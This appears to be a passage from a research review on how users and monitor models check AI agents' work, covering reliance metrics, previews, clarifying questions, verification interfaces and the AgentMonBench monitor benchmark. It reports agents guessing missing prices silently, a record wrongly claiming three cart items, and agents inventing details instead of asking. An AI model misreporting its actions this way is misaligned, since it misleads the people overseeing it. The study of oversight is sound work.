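The share of correct verdicts counts both kinds of mistake equally, although one is often worse than the other. Rejecting a good result wastes some work, but accepting a faulty one may do far more harm. C catches two more faults than B but wrongly rejects six more good results. C's review is therefore worth having only if a missed fault is more than three times as harmful as a wrongly rejected result, before counting the time C spends on it.

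These rates are also uncertain when faults are rare. A caught six of the 20 faulty results and C caught two, but two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. A study needs many faulty results, or many users, to tell a real difference from chance.

### Interruptions, checking time and final quality

Researchers can also count how often users stop an agent or override its choices. Frequent interruptions may come from distrust, or from an engaged expert who knows when to redirect the agent. Few interruptions may mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is watching. Later evidence on oversight will show that feeling in control, stepping in often and catching faults are distinct from one another.

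Checking time is just as ambiguous, because ten minutes spent on a change could reflect careful review, a confusing trace or a phone call. A reviewer who knows the code may find a fault in seconds that a newcomer misses after an hour. Measuring time is essential for working out whether delegation saves effort, but a detection rate is also needed to show what the checking achieved.

Another approach is to judge the final product, for example by whether the code works or the forecast is accurate. Users ultimately care about this, but it mixes the agent's skill with the user's. If the agent improved from 80 correct results in 100 to 95, user B's verdicts would be 95% correct without any change in what B does. Measuring final quality also requires a standard of truth beyond the visible tests, since silent defects pass those tests by definition.

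A combined score can improve even when people get no better at catching mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

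Schemmer and colleagues designed two measures to show whether people follow AI advice when they should. Participants first answer a question alone, then see the AI system's answer and decide whether to change their own. Only cases where exactly one of the two initial answers is right count:

relative AI reliance = times the user switched to a correct answer ÷ times the user was wrong and the AI was right

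relative self-reliance = times the user kept a correct answer ÷ times the user was right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Suppose a user and an AI system answer 100 questions. In 20 cases the user is initially wrong and the system is right, and the user switches to the system's answer in 12 of them, so relative AI reliance is 0.6. In another 10 cases the user is initially right and the system is wrong, and the user keeps the right answer in 7, so relative self-reliance is 0.7. Compared with the system alone, the pair gains 7 correct answers and loses 8. If the pair matches the system on the other 70 questions, it gets one fewer answer right overall.

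Comparing a user's initial answer with their final one shows what the advice changed. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the user and the system were both wrong from the start, because the advice did not mislead the user. Raees and Papangelis explain that older measures count these cases as over-reliance because the user ended up with the same wrong answer as the system.

In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words that had influenced the system raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (from 71.9% to 69.5%). Seeing more of the system's reasons did not raise average trust, which was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them. This is a small piece of evidence against the first premise, but the task was so hard that people were right only slightly more often than chance.

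These measures suit advice better than delegated work. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug or analyse 1,000 customer records usually has no answer of their own to compare with the result. To produce one, they would have to do the job by hand, which delegation is supposed to avoid. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can make their own prediction in each case. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first changes behaviour, because people may stick to their initial answer or rely less on the system after thinking about the problem. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. Much of what researchers know about appropriate reliance therefore comes from people who had already attempted the task.

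Rejecting an agent's faulty code also leaves the user without working code, whereas rejecting wrong advice on a yes-or-no question gives them the right answer. The two measures can apply to parts of delegated work where the user already has a view, as when a developer has diagnosed a bug before seeing the agent's fix. For most delegated work, detection and false-rejection rates are more practical because researchers only need to know which results are faulty.

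Delegation can also involve deciding whether to hand over a task before seeing the AI's answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 expert players in 24 matches of a quiz game with AI teammates. The players made 387 decisions about whether to let a teammate answer without seeing its answer first, and 1,440 about whether to adopt a suggestion they had seen. When a player and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. Acceptance and detection rates cover only decisions about visible answers, so they don't measure the decision to hand over a task unseen, which is the subject of the second premise.

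### Testing the first two premises

To test whether poor understanding lowers confidence, researchers should give users the same work by the same agent, including both correct and faulty results, and randomly vary how much of the trace they see. They should measure understanding with questions that have right answers, because Chromik and colleagues' participants overrated their understanding until they saw their scores. Before learning whether a result was correct, users should state how likely it is to be right and complete a short trust scale. If a fuller trace lowers confidence only when the work is faulty, users have learned something true about the agent. If poor understanding itself lowers confidence, users who understand less will be less confident even when the work is good.

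To test the second premise, a study must have users actually choose whether to delegate before they see any result. Researchers should ask how confident users are in the agent for that task before they choose, much as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares the trust people report after one problem with their decision on the next. The tasks should differ in how serious a mistake would be and how easily the user can undo it, and the user should bear some of the consequences. The study should also record users' confidence in their own ability, their deadlines and any rules on confidentiality or responsibility, since each could explain why someone chooses not to delegate.

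Researchers could test whether confidence leads users to hand over more critical tasks by showing a randomly chosen group a stronger record of the agent's past work than other users see. They would also have to record the tasks that users kept for themselves, because an agent's logs contain only the tasks it was given.

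## Plans, previews and reasons shown before and during the work

While the user can still change the outcome, an agent can offer a plan for editing, preview its next action, give a reason, let the user watch the work live, or ask a question when the instructions are unclear. In the shop example, any of these could have revealed that the agent was going to delete 200 customer records, but each has limitations.

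| Method | What the owner could catch | What the owner could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | A step such as "delete incomplete records", before the agent takes it | A deletion hidden behind "clean the data", or a slip in carrying out a sound plan |
| Preview of the next action | The agent is about to delete 200 records | Those customers spend less than the rest |
| Stated reason | A misunderstanding, for example if the agent explains that it is preparing a mailing list | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
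| Live view | An unexpected action, in time to stop the agent | Steps that pass too quickly to read, and checks the agent never makes |
| Clarifying question | A choice that depends on the owner's purpose, such as whether the average should cover customers with missing details | Choices the agent makes without asking |

### What users ask for

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines what people want from agents that operate websites and apps. The researchers, most of them at Apple, reviewed nine such agents and sorted their features into a taxonomy. They then had 20 people try an agent that a researcher was actually operating behind the scenes. Each person gave it six tasks that involved booking a holiday rental or shopping online, according to a companion paper, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*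 (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025). The tasks included ambiguous requests, errors and high-risk steps.

According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple study finds users want AI agents that explain themselves*, participants wanted to know what the agent was doing but didn't want to supervise every click. They quickly lost trust when it made assumptions without telling them. When several options fitted a request, they wanted the agent to stop and ask. They wanted more explanation on unfamiliar websites than for routine tasks.

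These preferences fit the first premise, since people disliked being uninformed. But Liang and colleagues analysed the sessions by sorting participants' remarks into themes, so their results show what people wanted, not whether explanations helped them notice the agent's mistakes.

### Editing the plan and approving each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent's work more accurately when they take part in it. The analysis covered 248 people, who each used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those of 2026. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment.

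Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Some could approve each action before the agent took it, correct it with written feedback, or choose a different action themselves. Each of the four groups had both kinds of control, one of them, or neither.

The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Participants were right if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. The researchers scored trust in the finished result the same way, and also checked whether the agent had done the task correctly.

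| Group | People | Right verdicts on plans | Right verdicts on results | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No involvement | 63 | 51% | 66% | 54% |
| Approved actions | 64 | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| Edited plans | 61 | 50% | 64% | 47% |
| Did both | 60 | 50% | 65% | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement significantly improved people's judgments of the results or consistently improved the agent's performance across tasks. The analysis of those judgments excludes tasks where a participant had made the plan worse.

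Three of the agent's six original plans were sound and three were flawed, so a participant who trusted every plan without reading it would also have been right 50% of the time. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan.

The currency task helps explain why. The user asked the agent to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then to sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both transactions with the right amounts, but put them under one main step. Since the agent took only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Comparing the plan with the request would not have revealed the fault; users had to remember from the tutorial how the agent turned steps into actions.

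The credit-card plan had a similar gap. The user gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for looking up the full number. Such plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for, He and colleagues suggest. One participant who found planning difficult wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Editing helped a little with the currency task. None of the participants who couldn't edit the plan got a correct result, compared with 10% and 13% in the two groups that could. But editing made good plans worse. The three plans that started with a rating of 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In one of those tasks, setting an alarm, the agent succeeded for 95% and 89% of participants who couldn't edit the plan, but for only 75% and 82% of those who could. The invitation to edit may have encouraged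 people to change things that were already right.

Approving actions was most useful when the agent had a good plan but carried it out badly. For a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to select an itinerary that didn't match the request. In the two groups that approved actions, 22% and 23% of participants ended up with a correct trip, compared with 3% and 6% in the other two. Participants who approved actions could see a mistake that the plan could not have shown, yet more than three-quarters of them still got the wrong trip.

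The agent failed 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, or about a third. In nearly half of those failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action. Approving a plan therefore gave users limited assurance about the result, at least with this model.

Participants who edited plans were less confident about the planning, and those who approved actions were less confident about the execution. Both kinds of involvement added to mental workload, but scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Across all groups, people with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more but judged its results slightly less accurately (a correlation of −0.20).

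The lower confidence fits poorly with the first premise, because people closer to the work felt less sure of it. But all four groups gave a verdict on the plan, so the experiment mainly varied how much control people had, and only partly how much they could see. It also can't separate the effects of risk and plan quality, because the three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that pilot participants had considered riskier. Participants also could not return to the plan once execution had begun, so someone who noticed that the agent had skipped the dollar sale could not add it.

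### Previews with reasons

In He and colleagues' experiment, people had to act on the information they received. An agent can also just tell the user what it will do and why. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) tested this with a shopping assistant that worked in two modes. In one, it recommended a product and left the clicking to the participant. In the other, it added the product to the cart, applied any coupon and chose the delivery option, and the participant could undo or change its choices. Everyone tried both modes, in three short tasks with no real payment.

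Half the participants saw only brief notices of what the assistant recommended or did. The other half also saw a preview of the planned actions and a short reason, such as how the product met the price limit. The researchers recruited 80 people and analysed results from 72, excluding four for poor eye-tracking data and four for failing a check on the experimental conditions.

| Average per task | Recommends, brief notices | Acts, brief notices | Recommends, preview and reason | Acts, preview and reason |
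|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.97 | 3.61 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Feeling of control | 4.59 | 4.03 | 4.68 | 4.83 |
| Unease | 3.72 | 4.44 | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| Time in seconds | 177 | 150 | 180 | 150 |
| Tasks with an override | 33% | 57% | 32% | 56% |

With brief notices, people trusted the assistant less when it acted for them than when it recommended, but with a preview and a reason, they trusted it more when it acted. When the assistant acted, the fuller messages raised trust by 1.51 points and the feeling of control by 0.81. They also lowered unease in both modes, although the abstract lists unease among the things that transparency "enhanced". With either type of message, people were more uneasy when the assistant acted than when it recommended.

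The size of the trust effect is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. The paper describes a scale from 1 to 5 but reports an average of 5.12, so either the description or the scores must be wrong. The effect is also about three times the standard deviation of the ratings, which is very large for a few lines of text.

In the eye-tracking data, people who saw a preview looked at the updated cart or its controls 331 milliseconds sooner after the assistant acted. The paper calls this faster verification, but people can look at a cart without checking its contents. Participants who saw a preview also looked back and forth between the chat and the controls less often, 9.2 times per task compared with 13.1. They may have found what they needed more easily or checked less.

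The preview had no reliable effect on whether participants overrode the assistant's choices. The odds ratio was 0.92, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 2.07, so the experiment can't rule out that previews halved or doubled the odds of an override. It also didn't distinguish people who corrected a mistake from people who preferred another product. The paper leaves it to future research to test what happens when the agent fails, so nobody can tell from these results whether the extra trust would have lasted after a bad purchase or helped to cause one.

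In *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023), 60 people played *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simple software partner. Half of them could see the partner's intentions, from its overall goal down to its next movement. After 50 rounds of 50 seconds each, these players trusted the partner more than the others did and thought it had contributed more to the team, but their scores were no better.

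Le Guillou and colleagues interpret the higher rating of the partner's contribution as a sign of acceptance, but they never let players choose whether to hand over control. Seeing the partner's intentions may have had some practical benefit, since players who saw them pressed fewer keys for a similar score. But players who rated the partner's contribution higher tended to score lower, which suggests that working alone was often the better strategy. Information about intentions had made people trust a partner that wasn't helping them much.

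Both experiments partly support the first premise, because people who knew less about what the agent intended trusted it less. But an explanation can restore that trust without improving the agent or the user's ability to judge it. Lower trust may even be useful if it prompts someone to look more closely before accepting a payment or a code change.

### Clarifying questions

A clarifying question can prevent a mistake that the user would otherwise have to find. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) notes that an agent acting too soon on a vague request may do something irreversible. The paper argues that language models are poor at recognising when to ask because their training mainly teaches them to answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which agents tended to invent missing details for their tools instead of asking for them.

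*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents succeeded more consistently when repeating the same task if its instructions were rewritten beforehand to state more explicitly what counted as success. An agent that asks a good question could get the same details from a user who hadn't thought to mention them.

Questions from an assistant also change how carefully people check its answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people ask a chat assistant for help with everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Each person received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them.

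| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted more of the agent's answers, both correct and incorrect, but were hardly better at telling them apart. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. These rates don't measure judgement alone, because some people asked for changes to a correct answer as a matter of taste.

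The assistant's questions seem to have drawn attention away from related faults. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. A faulty answer recommended a lock that they could install themselves, as they preferred, but that would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned a part the assistant hadn't mentioned. They may have felt that the matter was settled, or liked the answer because it visibly reflected their choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

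Participants who answered questions also felt that the assistant understood their needs better (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and felt less need to double-check its answers, but their general trust in it was not significantly higher. They relied on the assistant more because they felt that it understood them, or because its answers seemed to suit them, rather than because they understood it better, as in the first premise. The assistant gave only prewritten recommendations, and people might check more carefully if it were about to place the order.

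### Trust and control for their own sake

A defender of plans and previews could reply that they do more than catch errors. People have a legitimate interest in deciding how an agent spends their money or what it writes in their name, even if the agent would choose equally well without them. Many of these choices have no right answer. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people asked for changes based on personal preference in 19% of cases when the assistant asked no questions and in 11% when it did, presumably because it had already taken their wishes into account. Counting only missed faults would leave out that benefit.

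Trust also has practical value, because people can't benefit from an agent they are unwilling to use. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became willing to work with an imperfect algorithm once they could modify its results. If an agent is reliable, an explanation that overcomes a user's reluctance is useful even if it doesn't help them spot errors.

This reply is convincing for matters of taste. It is weaker for trust, because trust benefits users only if the agent deserves it, and the same preview could make a careless agent more appealing. People can also feel more in control without gaining any new power. In the shopping experiment, both groups had the same options to undo and edit, but those who saw previews felt more in control when the assistant acted. That feeling might be justified if the previews helped them use those options well, but the override figures neither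 confirm this nor rule it out.

Real control takes effort that some people don't want to put in. One participant in He and colleagues' study found the plans far too detailed and doubted that people needed to see them "as long as the job gets done". He and colleagues suggest letting the agent simulate the whole task first, so that the user can see the plan and its outcome together before deciding whether to step in. In the currency task, a trial run would have ended with one transaction instead of two. A user could have noticed that without knowing how the agent turned steps into actions.

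## Records and summaries shown after the work is done

Plans, previews and questions help only users who pay attention while the agent works, but many people delegate so they can do something else. They come back to a finished result and a record of how the agent produced it. A good record helps them reject faulty results in less time than it would take them to do the job themselves.

### When checking is cheaper than trusting

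The main theory of what makes such a record useful predates today's agents and comes from experiments in which an AI system gave advice and a person made the decision. People who saw the system's reasons often failed to notice when it was wrong, though researchers had hoped the reasons would help them do so. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) discusses a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations.

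Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people in such experiments were making a choice about effort. A person can accept the advice, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, reading the explanation took about as much effort as answering the question without help, so the explanation gave people little reason to check. A simplified version of the argument is that checking pays when

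cost of checking < chance that the check reveals an error × loss avoided by catching it

Suppose one result in ten is wrong, a check finds half of the wrong ones, and a missed error takes an hour to repair. A check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes. If the agent's record takes ten minutes to read, the user has a good reason to accept the result without reading the record.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI system. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice when the mazes were hard, but made no difference when they were easy. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more, and people also accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money. Overreliance therefore seems to depend partly on effort and reward, which designers and employers can change.

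*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Someone shown a highlighted path through a maze can check it by following it to the exit, without searching the maze. Highlighted words in a hotel review show what influenced the AI, but not whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification, and by whether people with AI advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People with AI advice did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld could see each study's outcome when they classified its explanations.

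They also think it mostly doesn't matter whether an explanation faithfully describes how the system reached its answer. A valid path proves that the maze has an exit, however the system found it. This is right when users can check the answer themselves. But a user who wants to know whether an agent deleted files or sent an email along the way needs a truthful record of its actions.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies the theory to code review by asking what an explanation lets the reviewer check that was impossible or impractical to check before. If an agent changes who can open a file, the reviewer can test the change with a list of people who should be refused access and a program that tries to log in as each of them, whereas a paragraph about why the change is safe gives the reviewer nothing to test.

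### Why ten of twelve aquarium answers were wrong

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web and runs code. The system shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, gave it three tasks to do at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again.

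They ended up with a wrong result in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to answer a question about the Seattle Aquarium. The question was how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save on four visits a year by buying annual passes instead of day tickets:

saving = 4 × cost of one day's tickets − cost of annual passes

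The arithmetic is easy, but the agent had trouble finding the prices. The most common error, made in six attempts, was estimating the youth price after failing to find it. If the agent estimated one child's day ticket $5 too high, the saving would be $20 too high, and the final figure would look just as plausible. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of those three worked out the right answer.

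Other choices also affected the result. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation: an average, the highest price, or weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents have a separate price. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent didn't provide them. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count would have found at least as many errors.

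A participant could spot a problem and still not get a correct answer, so the ten failures don't measure detection alone. Some participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the failed pizza order, the record showed that the agent had added three items to the cart when it had added only two, and the participant read and believed the record.

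Nine of the twelve found the record long-winded, repetitive or hard to follow. This fits the theory, since a record is little use if finding the evidence in it takes longer than people are willing to spend.

### Flowcharts, citations and lists of assumptions

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next designed three shorter displays:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short written justification with citations, in which clicking on an underlined phrase opens the relevant screenshot
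- a checklist of requirements that a correct answer must meet, with a list of assumptions the agent made

The researchers prepared all three displays by hand. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They could also open the full record. Each display had its own three tasks, and the agent had answered two of them wrongly.

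| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on a wrong answer | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |
| Average time on a right answer | 320 seconds | 574 seconds | 492 seconds |

Participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers counted this as correct for some tasks. The times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons, so checking would probably be quicker in normal use.

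The participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". But a sensible process can produce a wrong answer if the agent misreads one price or skips one filter, and a summary of the process doesn't show such mistakes. In the shop example, a flowchart might show the agent loading the data, cleaning it and calculating an average, which looks competent. A list of assumptions could state that the average leaves out 200 customers with missing details, which the owner could then question.

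Some participants using the list felt lost without the order of events, and they went back to the full record eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. This may help explain why the list was slowest to use on wrong answers. It also makes the higher detection rate harder to interpret, because people may have caught more errors by spending longer on the full record rather than by using the list.

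The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 detections out of 23, so the best and worst displays differ by six detections. Because each display had different tasks, the flowchart's wrong answers may have been harder to spot. The ranking justifies testing lists of assumptions further but doesn't prove that they work better.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what would help them. On average, they liked the full record least of the four options, but those who also ranked the options for checking put it first. Every option was ranked first overall by at least one participant and last by another.

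### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The final study in the series combined these ideas. The new interface kept the full record and added highlights, links to the original websites, a short summary, and a list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found out. Clicking on an item opened the matching text and screenshot.

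Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the plain record. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks between the two interfaces, so this comparison is fairer than the one between the three displays. The paper gives accuracy only for right and wrong answers together, but the separate figures in the second and third rows follow from its averages.

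| | Plain record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

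People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the plain record. Accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two right answers that people had rejected with the plain record. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but they also felt more confident when they missed one.

The researchers describe the size of these effects with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate effects:

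g = (difference between averages ÷ pooled standard deviation) × correction

Average confidence in wrong answers that people accepted differed by 4.82 − 3.64 = 1.18 points. Dividing this by the pooled standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, and multiplying by a correction of about 0.96 for the 22 verdicts gives a g of 0.85. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The value of g was −0.65 for the time taken to detect an error, where the minus sign means faster detection, and 0.18 for overall accuracy.

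All three estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on misplaced confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be negligible or very large. The interval for speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so the new interface may not have made error-finding faster. The calculation for these subsets also treats the verdicts as independent, but the same 12 people gave all of them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

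If the effect on confidence is real, it makes mistakes harder to recover from. With the plain record, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so they could have used their doubts to decide what to recheck. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both.

The green ticks may partly explain this result. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own record, so participants would see a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. A clearer record can therefore make people more confident without helping them notice more errors, which bears on the argument's first premise.

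A product would have to generate these lists and highlights automatically, and it might miss assumptions that a careful researcher would include. Participants in the study could also search the web and redo the task themselves with either interface, which may have hidden a real difference between the two. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before.

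### Checking an answer on the live page

Users have to read screenshots and summaries, whereas *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that lets them check a web agent's answer by using the web pages the agent visited. The researchers first examined 96 recorded tasks. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps and visited 5.2 pages per task, but a person needed only 3.1 of those steps and 2.2 of those pages to verify the answer. An ordinary link to a source often isn't enough, because it may open the page without the agent's search terms and filters.

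HANSEL converts the agent's log into a standard list of steps that shows what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the page address at each step. A language model reads the request, the answer and this list, and selects the pages and passages that the answer depends on. HANSEL then opens those pages in a built-in browser, repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filters, and highlights the passages in red.

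In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent applies the student filter and sorts by price, but searches in Highland Park, a different city. The user can see the wrong location in the search box, change it to Detroit and get the right list without starting again. Under the cost-benefit theory, the visible search settings are a good explanation because they make the agent's work easy to check and correct.

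According to two researchers' annotations, 80% of the pages the model selected were relevant, and it selected 86% of all relevant pages. A user who looks only at the selected pages would therefore miss about one relevant page in seven.

Fourteen people recruited at a university did eight tasks, alternating between HANSEL and a standard interface that showed the answer, source links and a log of steps. The agent had answered half of the tasks incorrectly. Participants had up to five minutes to submit the correct answer, so when the agent was wrong, they had to notice the error and fix it.

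| | Standard interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 75% (42 of 56) | 82% (46 of 56) |
| When the agent was wrong | 61% (17 of 28) | 68% (19 of 28) |
| When the agent was right | 89% (25 of 28) | 96% (27 of 28) |
| Average time for a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People reached correct answers 22% faster with HANSEL than with the standard interface and reported less effort, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference in accuracy was not significant and could easily be due to chance. Participants never left the tool in half of the tasks they answered correctly with HANSEL, compared with 5% for the standard interface, where they often repeated the agent's search in a separate browser.

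In Zhang and colleagues' study, as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, participants' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for the errors that participants missed, so it isn't clear whether the extra confidence was misplaced. But they saw some participants check only that the agent had taken the expected steps, and accept the answer without checking whether those steps were right.

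This evidence is stronger in one respect than the Magentic-UI studies, because the tool produced its highlights automatically. But a researcher watched each session, and participants knew they were supposed to find the correct answer. People who check an agent's work between meetings may be less thorough.

HANSEL also leaves out some of what the agent did, because it is designed to verify answers. It instructs the language model to omit plans that the agent abandoned, since they don't support the final answer. This keeps the display short, but if an agent filled in a form on one website, gave up and found the answer on another, the form would probably not appear.

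### A second model that searches the record

All these displays leave the user to recognise which of the agent's choices matter. Sun and colleagues, whose planted software faults appeared earlier, studied whether a second language model could do this. This model, which they call a monitor, searches for consequential decisions that the user should confirm and points to the evidence. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three tests with 100 cases each:

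- Missing requirements: the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents of software projects, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer specify.
- Changed behaviour: the monitor has to find the five planted substitutions in each project.
- Real sessions: the monitor reads a coding session up to just before the user objected to something, and has to identify the decision that the user should have been asked to confirm.

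A monitor can read either the raw record or a reorganised version that Sun and colleagues call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which brings the scattered evidence together. Its input is either a software project with its task document or the log of an agent's session. For a session, it works as follows:

1. It divides the record into small pieces, such as one paragraph of the agent's reply or one tool call with its result, and keeps track of where each piece came from.
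2. It groups the pieces that belong to the same activity into what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported.
3. It groups activities by task and links related tasks, for example when one refers to another.

For software, each group has a condition, an operation and a result. The links show which functions call each other or pass data. Fixed rules build the graph without a language model. The monitor then reads the relevant parts of the graph alongside the task's requirements.

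In the shop example, the graph could put the owner's request for the average of 1,000 customers next to the command that deleted 200 records and the report that the agent had "cleaned the data", but the monitor would still have to recognise that the deletion matters.

The table averages Sun and colleagues' results for eight models. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | What the score measures | Raw record | Graph |
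|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | Identifying the deleted requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Changed behaviour | Locating the changed lines of code | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Changed behaviour | Describing the changes correctly | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Real sessions | Identifying the decision to confirm | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Real sessions | Citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The graph improved most scores for most models, but it helped them locate changed code much more than it helped them describe the changes. Two other language models graded the descriptions and decisions, so those scores depend partly on the graders' judgement. The scores for locating code and citing evidence come from fixed rules.

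Long records were harder to monitor. In the real sessions, three models reading the raw record cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of cases but only 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. But Sun and colleagues examined these models' failures on real sessions and found that the monitor had been shown the relevant evidence every time. Like the participants who accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, the monitors often failed to interpret the evidence correctly.

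A monitor also has to avoid flagging sessions that don't need the user's attention. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 real sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions that needed attention and 16% of those that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, which is little better than flagging everything.

These error rates matter more when serious decisions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions contain one. GLM-5.3 would flag 27 of those 50 and 152 of the other 950, so only about 15% of its warnings would be justified. A user who investigated every warning would spend most of their time checking false alarms and still miss 23 of the 50 serious decisions.

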